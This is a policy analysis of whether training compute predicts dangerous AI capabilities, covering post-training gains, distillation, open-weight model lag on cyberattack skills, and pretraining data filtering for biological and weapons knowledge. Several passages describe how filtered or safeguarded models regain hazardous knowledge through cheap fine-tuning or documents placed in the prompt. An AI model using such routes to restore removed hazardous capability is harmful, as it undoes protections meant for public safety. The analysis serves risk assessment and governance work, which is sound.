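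Davidson and colleagues recommended a safety buffer for this reason, with protective measures starting below the capability level that people consider dangerous. Most of the gains they studied were above 5 and many were above 20. To allow for one such gain, a warning level in FLOP would have to be 5 to 20 times lower than the compute at which the unimproved model becomes dangerous. Several improvements together could require a larger buffer, but nobody had measured how much their gains add up. People other than the developer can also make these improvements, because many can afford to fine-tune a published model or write agent software for it.

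### Does post-training still need a large base model?

Post-training works best on a model that is already strong, and strong base models have required a lot of compute. Epoch AI therefore expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. If so, compute could still indicate which models might cross a capability threshold, even if it couldn't predict when.

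The base model matters in DeepSeek's method because the model needs correct answers to learn from. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6 per cent chance of including a correct one. If it solves the problem once in 20 attempts, the chance is 56 per cent.

Experiments also suggest that stronger or larger pre-trained models generally do better after reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Copies that were more likely beforehand to solve a problem within a set number of attempts generally did better afterwards. For the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra pre-training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning. Versions with lower loss before reinforcement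 learning had higher reward after it. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned more from the same compute, though not in steady proportion to their size. These experiments used models far smaller than frontier models.

A stronger claim is that reinforcement learning adds no new capabilities and only makes a base model's rare successes common. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence for this view. Models trained with reinforcement learning do better than their base models when each has a few attempts, but the base models often catch up when both have many. If the claim is right, evaluators could detect a future capability by giving the base model enough attempts.

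That test would miss some capabilities. During Composer 2's reinforcement learning, the success rate over several attempts rose along with the average, which suggests that the model was learning to solve problems it could not solve before. Epoch AI also thinks reinforcement learning has let models complete some long tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of computation.

The quality of a base model also depends on more than its compute. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1-Zero, used less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. *Primitives and Paths* cites experiments in which changing the mix of pre-training data changed which behaviours reinforcement learning later strengthened. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) ranked three small models by how well they could tell better answers from worse ones, and their ranking after reinforcement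 learning on health questions was broadly the same. Three models are too few to validate the test, but it measures the base model directly and needs no FLOP figure.

A company can also post-train a base model that it didn't pay to train. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had published for anyone to use. Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute, so it evidently expects a better base to help. But once a strong enough base model is public, the large training run that a monitor might have noticed has already happened. The first model to cross a dangerous capability threshold may then come from a company whose own training compute is modest.

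## Does distillation hide the first crossing of a threshold, or only speed its spread?

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It mainly makes a capability spread faster and more cheaply. It rarely hides the first crossing of a threshold from the company that trained the teacher, but it can hide it from regulators and the public. In 2026, models that anyone can download trailed the best closed models by roughly four to eight months, and outsiders can't count on much more warning than that.

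### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns which token actually came next in a text. In distillation on output probabilities, it learns the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the text contains only "Canberra". A teacher might give "Canberra" 90 per cent, "Sydney" 6 per cent and "bread" almost nothing, which tells the student more about the subject. The student minimises:

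distillation loss = −Σ p × ln(q)

Here p is the probability the teacher assigns to a token, q is the probability the student assigns to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This method requires the teacher's probabilities, so it mostly suits a company distilling its own model.

Distillation on generated text requires only the teacher model's answers. The teacher generates solutions, often with its reasoning, and the student model trains on them as it would on human writing. Any customer of a closed model can collect such text, although the developer may forbid using it for training.

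A small student needs fewer operations for each token, and it learns more from each token of the teacher's output than from ordinary text. It also avoids the compute-intensive search for solutions. Reinforcement learning teaches a model little about problems it almost never solves, but a student can train on a teacher's correct solutions to them.

Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and took 3 per cent as much compute to train.

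In January 2025, DeepSeek used generated text to distill its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models, fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent on the mathematics competition AIME 2024, close to R1's 79.8. When DeepSeek instead applied more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly to the same base model, the resulting model scored only 47 per cent.

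If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student read each one twice, the fine-tuning took 6 × 32 billion × 8 billion = 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 1/2,000 of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1. But Alibaba had already pre-trained the student's base model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Distillation avoided the compute needed to discover how to reason well, but it still required the compute for a good base model.

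For a narrow skill, the base model can be much smaller. Erben and colleagues cite work on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent on it. Fine-tuning on synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent. This fine-tuning used about 2 per cent of the model's original training compute. Even models with 125 million parameters reached 63 per cent, but models that small seem to lack the larger ones' ability to reason across different subjects.

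### Why the large run should come first

If a student can copy only what its teacher can do, another model must have crossed the threshold first. If new capabilities require a lot of compute, that earlier model came from a large training run. Someone monitoring large runs would then have had a chance to notice the capability before copies trained with little compute appeared.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled study of distillation, mostly supports this argument. The researchers trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation beat ordinary training if a teacher already existed and the student's compute stayed below a limit that rose with the student's size. When the researchers also counted the compute used to train the teacher, the best student was always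 worse than a model of the same size trained directly with the same total compute. A company therefore can't reach a new level of loss with less compute by first training a teacher just to produce one student.

Improving the teacher doesn't always help either. Past a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it closely. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap.

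These results concern loss on web text, in models far smaller than today's frontier models, so they don't establish that a dangerous skill follows the same rule. The argument can fail in four ways.

### Outsiders may see the student first

Companies often distill a large model into a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with help from a larger model called Behemoth. It released the two smaller models in April 2025 but not Behemoth, so anyone who tested only released models could not measure what Behemoth was able to do.

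Meta at least announced that Behemoth existed. Another company might keep its teacher secret, either to protect its lead or because the teacher is too expensive to offer to customers. The public would then first see a dangerous capability in a model trained with modest compute. Analysts might conclude that training methods had suddenly improved, when the cause was a large training run they didn't know about.

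The developer still gets a warning in this case, as long as it tests the teacher before distilling it. The public gets no warning, and a regulator gets one only if the law covers models that a company uses internally or if someone else, such as the cloud company that rented out the chips, reports the run.

### A student can surpass its teacher

In some of Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the student reached a lower loss than its teacher. A student can surpass its teacher by much more if it learns from outputs that took the teacher a lot of computation to produce.

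AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go, is the clearest case. It learned entirely by playing against itself. On each turn, a neural network suggested promising moves. A search procedure used the network to explore how the game might continue, and chose a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training adjusted the network to suggest the search's choice without searching. The next search used the improved network and so found still better moves.

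In AlphaGo Zero, the teacher was the network with search, and the student was the same network without it. The student learned from the teacher, and by repeating this cycle AlphaGo Zero surpassed every earlier Go program, including those trained on human experts' games. No larger model had taught it to play that well, so anyone watching for a stronger teacher would have had no warning.

Erben and colleagues estimate that the search used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and that training on that move used about 10¹¹. A count of the training alone would have left out 99.8 per cent of the computation. A count based on the number of chips and their running time would have included the search, so the first crossing would have been visible as heavy use of compute.

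Developers can use a similar cycle for language models on tasks with checkable answers by training a student only on the teacher's correct attempts. The student may then solve problems on its first attempt that the teacher solved only occasionally. Suppose a threshold is a 50 per cent success rate on the first attempt, and the teacher's rate is 20 per cent on every problem. With ten independent attempts at each, the teacher would solve 89 per cent of the problems at least once. A student trained on those successes could cross the threshold even though its teacher never did.

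In this case, the developer can also lose its warning if it tests the teacher only with the teacher's usual amount of computation. It would recover much of that warning by testing the teacher with many attempts, or with the search procedure used in training.

Testing the teacher would not help if another company used a published teacher model to build a student that crossed the threshold with a small training run. The teacher's developer and the regulator would both have correctly found the teacher safe, and neither would have reason to watch the second company.

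### A student can combine several teachers

A student model can learn from several teachers with different strengths. Suppose a cyberattack has ten steps of finding flaws and ten steps of moving through a network, and all of them must succeed. One teacher succeeds at 97 per cent of the flaw-finding steps and 80 per cent of the network steps, and another has the opposite rates. Each teacher would complete the whole attack 8 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰ × 0.80¹⁰), but a student that learned the better skill from each would complete it 54 per cent of the time (0.97²⁰).

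If different companies own the two teachers, neither company's tests would reveal the danger. A regulator with both sets of results could notice it, especially if the results included a separate score for each kind of step. Testers could also run the two teachers together, using each for the steps it does better.

So far this is more of a theoretical possibility than a documented problem. In one case, the Allen Institute for AI had its model Tülu 405B and a pool of outside models answer the same prompts, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the answers, and trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. Tülu's average score rose from 58.2 to 61.2, according to Erben and colleagues. The improvement is useful but gives no sign that combining teachers produces sudden new capabilities. Erben and colleagues also consider it unlikely that a group of models working together would have high-impact capabilities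 if none of its members did. The earlier example suggests that this may not hold for tasks in which every step must succeed.

### The FLOP count may leave out the teacher

Busbridge and colleagues include the teacher in the cost of distillation. With the usual approximations, their formula becomes:

total compute ≈ 6 × S × D + 2 × T × D + 6 × T × D′

S and T are the numbers of parameters in the student and the teacher, and D and D′ are the numbers of tokens used to train them. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to produce the teacher's probabilities, and to train the teacher.

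Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a student model with 8 billion parameters is then trained on the teacher's output probabilities for 1 trillion tokens.

| Part of the total | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10²² | 0.1% |
| Producing the teacher's probabilities | 8.0 × 10²³ | 2.2% |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 97.7% |

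Epoch AI reports that current policies typically count only the first row. Erben and colleagues would also count the second row, but not the third, because the probabilities in the second are used to train this particular student. Depending on the rule, the student's training compute is 4.8 × 10²², 8.5 × 10²³ or 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range of almost 800-fold.

Generated text is harder to account for. GPT-4o generated the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, using about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Erben and colleagues would not count this compute because other developers can reuse the data, but the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count. Erben and colleagues also point out that an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains text from other models, or which models produced it. If the teacher is another company's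 closed model, the student's developer doesn't know the teacher's compute either.

None of these rules gives a figure that predicts the student's capability well. Leaving out the teacher's compute makes the student look weaker than it is, while counting all of it would make every small student of a frontier model look like a frontier model, however little it learned. Erben and colleagues know of no reliable way to work out what share of the teacher's compute a student has effectively inherited. A regulator might learn more by asking for the teachers' names and test results.

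If the count of a student's training compute leaves out the teacher's, the regulator loses its warning about the student. It may still have been warned of the first crossing, because the teacher's own run should already have exceeded the limit if it took place under the same regulator. The omission is more serious when a system teaches itself, as AlphaGo Zero did, because no separate teacher's run exists to trigger the limit. An incomplete count could then hide the first crossing.

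### How far open models lag behind

A capability spreads most widely when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it. The time open models take to match closed ones is therefore a practical measure of how long a first crossing stays contained.

In a data insight from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 ECI points since January. In October 2025, it had found a lag of three months and about 7 points.

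Today's best capability may take longer than four months to spread. An 8-point gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. If open models improve at the pace of those two releases, they will take about eight months to close the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that compares scores on private tests, also suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It warns, however, that outside companies sometimes host open models poorly, which would make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

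*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' cyberattack skills. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

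The open models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

AISI did not predict that open models would keep up with the large jumps it saw in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived. In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, with mixed results. In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The leading US models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. But Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which only four released closed models had done before. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't carry over to well-protected companies.

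By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind the frontier on cyber skills, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. It also reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. An open model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

Companies with little compute can follow the leaders this closely even though they could not have led. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148.2 on the ECI, about half a year after xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used roughly 86 times as much training compute, although the Grok 4 figure is speculative. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu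 (now Z.ai) combined.

### How much of the spread comes from distillation?

Distillation, better methods and better data all contribute to this catch-up progress. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is 20 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's 2025 experiment, so it could have taught a student model a great deal. But we can't tell from the number of exchanges how much they improved the finished models.

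The dispute over Kimi K3 involves the same uncertainty. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The article suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly at cyberattacks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few examples to copy. If so, blocking dangerous answers slows the spread of a capability as well as its direct misuse.

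Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* argues that distillation from closed US models accounts for at most a relatively small part of Kimi K3's ability. It instead credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms, architecture and training environments.

The cyber results fit The Decoder's explanation but don't confirm it, because Moonshot may have trained less on cyberattacks. Open models also trail by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of assembling IKEA furniture. No company has a reason to block answers about furniture, so a longer lag on one skill can have other causes.

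How rivals catch up matters for policy. A company can stop them from distilling its model's outputs by withholding the model, but this will delay the capability's spread much less if most of the catch-up comes from independent research.

### How long a first crossing stays contained

Based on the 2026 results, defenders should plan for an open model to match a closed model's dangerous capability four to eight months after the closed model's release. These are typical lags, so a developer could publish an unusually strong open model sooner, and a large jump in capability could take longer to copy. Judging by an Epoch AI finding from August 2025, models that run on a home computer have also matched frontier models within about a year.

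How much of this time people can use depends on when they learn of the crossing. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, finds that it has crossed a threshold, and releases it in March, and an open model matches it in September. The company and any regulator it tells immediately have eight months to prepare, while the public has six. If the company instead keeps the model internal and publishes the weights of an equally dangerous student model in June, it has had five months to prepare and the public has had none.

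A regulator who learned of the teacher's training run when it began would gain another two to four months, the usual length of the largest runs. But neither the regulator nor the company would yet know whether the model would cross the threshold.

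## How far does training data, rather than compute, decide what hazardous knowledge a model has?

Training data largely determines which specialised facts a model knows, while compute has more influence on how well it reasons. When researchers removed one subject from the training data and kept the compute the same, models became much weaker on that subject and changed little elsewhere. Compute is therefore a poor guide to hazards that depend on rare knowledge, but a better one to hazards such as cyberattacks, which draw on skills developers want every leading model to have.

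### Knowledge and reasoning

A model can't recall a village shop's opening hours if they weren't in its training data, however much compute was used to train it. It could still read them on the shop's website or guess them from the hours of similar shops, and better reasoning helps with both.

However, models can learn from very little text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) recalls that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from English documents that contained an occasional French phrase. A developer who wants to keep a model from learning something therefore has to remove nearly every trace of it from the training data.

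Many dangerous tasks require both knowledge and reasoning. Someone trying to produce a pathogen with a model's help would need facts about the organism and help working out why a procedure had failed. The experiments below mostly test factual knowledge, so they show more about what a model knows than about how much harm someone could do with it.

### Same compute, different data

To isolate the effect of data, researchers train two similar models and remove a subject from only one model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) removed text related to biological threats. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025), from Anthropic, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rathi and Radford removed medicine as a harmless stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to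 have dangerous abilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) removed several technical subjects.

The table gives the largest model in each study. The last two compute figures assume 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Study | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Documents with two or more terms from a list based on biothreat-related papers |
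| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" size | Not published | Documents that a classifier marked as harmful |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | Individual medical tokens, or whole medical documents |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 3 × 10²¹ | Papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in the Lisp language |

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, so they made two harder versions. The first leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Filtering the training data lowered the score on this version from 43 to 35 per cent, where guessing would give 25. In the second, the model rates each answer separately without seeing the alternatives. Filtering lowered that score from 36 to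 24 per cent, the level of guessing. The average on four general tests barely changed, from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent.

The filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training, many of them presumably harmless. Even a version with a second classifier to keep harmless documents added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect. The model's score on a test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which cut its margin above guessing by a third, with no significant loss on the general tests. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, so the filter could not remove much. Chen and colleagues also added a second check, using the classifier that best recognised harmful documents in their artificial test set, but this made the filter worse. They suspect that real training documents differed too much from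 the artificial ones.

The clearest result comes from medicine, where Rathi and Radford's models trained on filtered data scored about as well as guessing on two exams. Scores fell slightly in biology, which is closely related to medicine, but not noticeably in other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

### Data measured in compute

Rathi and Radford also expressed the effect of filtering as an amount of compute:

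compute slowdown = C / C*

When medical text was filtered out of the training data, the largest models tested needed far more compute to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. They needed about 30 times as much when whole documents were removed and over 7,000 times as much when individual tokens were removed. Removing tokens works better because it catches medical passages inside documents on other subjects.

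A 30-fold slowdown is equivalent to about 1.5 orders of magnitude of compute, and a 7,000-fold slowdown to 3.8. General ability among models trained with similar compute varies by only about 0.5 to 0.7 orders of magnitude. The 7,000-fold estimate is less certain because it implies a C* of about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The smallest model in the study took about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, if it also had 20 tokens per parameter, so the estimate seems to rest on extrapolating the unfiltered curve below that model.

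Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew. Roland and colleagues, who found the same, suggest that a small model improves on every subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can learn from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of any further improvement on a subject has to come from text about it.

If this trend continues, training data will matter even more in frontier models. But frontier models use thousands of times as much compute as any model in these studies, and Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that one attempt at filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, a much stronger model whose weights OpenAI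 published in 2025. The paper also leaves open whether models can infer dangerous knowledge from harmless data.

Filters also miss relevant documents. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, the filtered model could still learn from the unlabelled documents on the removed subjects. The filtering had little effect, as the model predicted text on those subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 per cent of its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as promising but notes that training text comes in many languages and that whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context. Both make a complete filter hard to build.

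Roland and colleagues mainly set out to test an alternative, in which training directs each hazardous subject into its own small part of the network so that the developer can switch that part off. With half the labels missing, this method left the model at 60 per cent of normal training on the removed subjects. The method also allows one training run, with one FLOP figure, to produce a version of a model with a hazardous body of knowledge and a version without it.

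### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text. Their filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred. Rathi and Radford similarly found that restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after a leading method for removing knowledge from a trained model.

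The protection from data filtering is still weak in absolute terms. By the six-operations formula, O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.04 per cent of the compute used to train the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Finding the right text may be a greater obstacle than paying for the compute. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover relatively harmless material, cost over $200,000 to make.

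A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, stopped models from using the abstracts this way. But every safeguard they tried failed when they combined further training with documents in the prompt.

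O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could find the same documents without a model's help, so the added danger may be small. That argument is weaker when the answer isn't in a single document and someone has to combine many technical papers, which a strong model can do much faster than a novice. As models do more of their own searching, missing training data limits them less and their reasoning ability matters more, so compute should become a somewhat better guide to these hazards.

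### Specialised biological models

Some of the most useful models in biology learn from sequences instead of ordinary text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in the string, and can then estimate how a mutation would affect a protein. Such a model can help design medicines, and possibly also more dangerous pathogens.

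Models trained on biological sequence data need little compute by the standards of general language models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for AI models in general and 10²³, a thousand times lower, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Performing 10²³ floating-point operations costs about $280,000 on Nvidia H100 chips, assuming $4 per chip-hour and 40 per cent utilisation.

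Even that line misses some widely used models, such as the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, Meta's protein language model, which took about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP to train. The largest version of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, would have been well above the line. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The compute threshold also did not depend on which sequences a model learned from. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. If they had replaced some of the other DNA with those genomes, training would have used the same number of FLOP.

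Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of such exclusions by training ESM-2 models with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. They compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The table gives the improvement from the smallest model to the largest, which took about 375 times as much compute to train.

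| Training data | Improvement on viral proteins | Improvement on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All proteins | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Viral proteins removed | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Without viral data, the extra compute brought only 36 per cent of the usual improvement on viral proteins (95 per cent interval: 13 to 60 per cent), but 99 per cent on other proteins. Compute still made a large difference in the models trained with viral data. More compute therefore helped most with the proteins that the training data covered.

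Most of the average loss came from one family of viruses, and scores for some others barely changed. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and no benchmark yet connects these scores to real-world danger.

They also found that training on the excluded sequences restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 even with the largest model. No recovery took more than 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/4,000 of the order's biological threshold. Most of the relevant sequences are already public, unlike the weapons-related text in O'Brien and colleagues' study.

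Even harmless data restored some of the ability. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.14 to 0.21, closing 63 per cent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the data removed by filtering still mattered.

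*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes further training the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on a group of related viruses, with one species held back. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, the model predicted the held-back species' sequences as well as it predicted harmless DNA of the kind in its original training data. This suggests that leaving a species out of the training data gives little protection if its relatives' sequences are available. The result does not establish that the model became dangerous, because predicting a sequence is much easier than designing a working virus.

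### Why cyber skill is harder to remove

A security flaw is usually a programming mistake, and finding one takes much of the same skill as fixing it. A developer could remove articles about hacking from the training data, but the model would still learn how programs work from ordinary code. Removing the code as well would ruin the model for programming, one of its main uses.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because filtering generally works for precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, but less well against broad tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Skill at cyberattacks has a similarly broad basis in the training data, though it is not a tendency of that kind.

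Roland and colleagues' results are consistent with this, even though their filter weakened models on cybersecurity. They removed research papers and measured how well the models predicted similar papers. A model could do badly on that test and still be good at finding flaws in code. The researchers warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a hazardous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. Their experiment with Lisp suggests that filtering can remove narrow programming knowledge, such as a rarely used language, while leaving general programming ability intact.

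Reinforcement learning also makes a model's cyber skill less dependent on text about attacks. Software can easily check whether an attack worked, so a model can learn attacks by trial and error, which is much harder with laboratory procedures.

None of these studies removed attack-related material from a strong programming model's training data and then measured the model's success at real attacks. The claim that cyber skill is hard to filter out therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what the skill consists of. Some evidence also suggests that cyber skill doesn't follow automatically from general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests but was far worse than leading US models at attacking the Chrome browser. Differences in data and post-training can evidently still matter for cyberattacks, even if removing the skill entirely is impractical.

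### Which hazards compute can predict

Compute predicts hazards limited by skill, such as cyberattacks, roughly as well as it predicts other individual skills. Leading developers all train on large amounts of code and want their models to program well, so a model far behind on compute is unlikely to be the first to cross a threshold that requires carrying out long, difficult attacks.

When a hazard depends mainly on what a model knows, a forecaster also needs to know what was in the training data. Suppose a developer has filtered out a subject by removing whole documents, and the 30-fold slowdown from the medical experiment also applies at the frontier. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a forecast based on FLOP alone would predict the model's knowledge of that subject more than two years too early. The opposite error, predicting the knowledge too late, is more dangerous. A developer with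 a thirtieth of the compute could match the filtered model's knowledge by leaving the subject in the training data.

A low-compute model could therefore be the first to have a narrow hazardous capability. The most likely case is a specialised biological model, because general language models aren't trained mainly on biological sequences, and specialised models can be useful with around 10²² FLOP of training compute. That is about 1/50,000 of the compute some outsiders guess was used to train Claude Mythos Preview.

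Such a crossing could also leave no time to prepare. Open general-purpose models have recently taken four to eight months to match closed ones, but Maiwald and colleagues note that developers of specialised biological models typically publish the weights. If one of those models were the first to cross a threshold, anyone could download it the day it was released.

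## How large is the step to the next model compared with the uncertainty about the threshold?

A new leading model typically has about three times the effective compute of the one before it, or half an order of magnitude more. Published estimates of how much effective compute a major capability needs are uncertain by 2 to 22 orders of magnitude. So even for hazards that depend on general skill, we can't tell from compute alone which model will cross a threshold. Under middling assumptions, any particular model has about an 8 per cent chance of being the one that crosses it.

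### The size of a step

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. The 90 per cent interval that Epoch AI gives is four- to sixfold. If better methods also make each operation three to six times as effective every year, then:

yearly growth in effective compute = log₁₀(5) + log₁₀(3 to 6) = 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude

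That is a 15- to 30-fold increase each year. A forecasting model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has a similar overall growth rate, but with different components. It assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, which multiply to 13-fold, or 1.1 orders of magnitude.

The size of a step depends on how often developers release a new leading model.

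| Months between models | Step in raw compute (orders of magnitude) | Step in effective compute (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 1.2 to 1.5 |

A step of 0.5 orders of magnitude is therefore four or five months of progress. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, the same step takes little more than two months.

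Some steps have been much larger. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2 (2.5 orders of magnitude), and GPT-4 took almost 70 times as much as GPT-3 (1.8 orders of magnitude). OpenAI's o1 gained as much general ability as would be expected from 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more training compute, although its training compute had probably barely grown.

Raw compute also grows unevenly within a company. A developer that keeps the same base model for two years and then catches up with the trend of fivefold growth per year will increase pre-training compute 25-fold in a single step.

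The steps between models may become smaller later in the decade. Epoch AI found that the duration of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If they did not compensate with more chips, growth in raw compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

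### How wide the published estimates are

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate a threshold in FLOP, and also the least certain. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No such model existed to measure, so she based her estimates on the computation that brains and evolution perform.

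The table gives the weight Cotra put on each basis and the median estimates from Epoch AI's summary of her work. Horizon length is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it.

| Basis of the estimate | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 20% |
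| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
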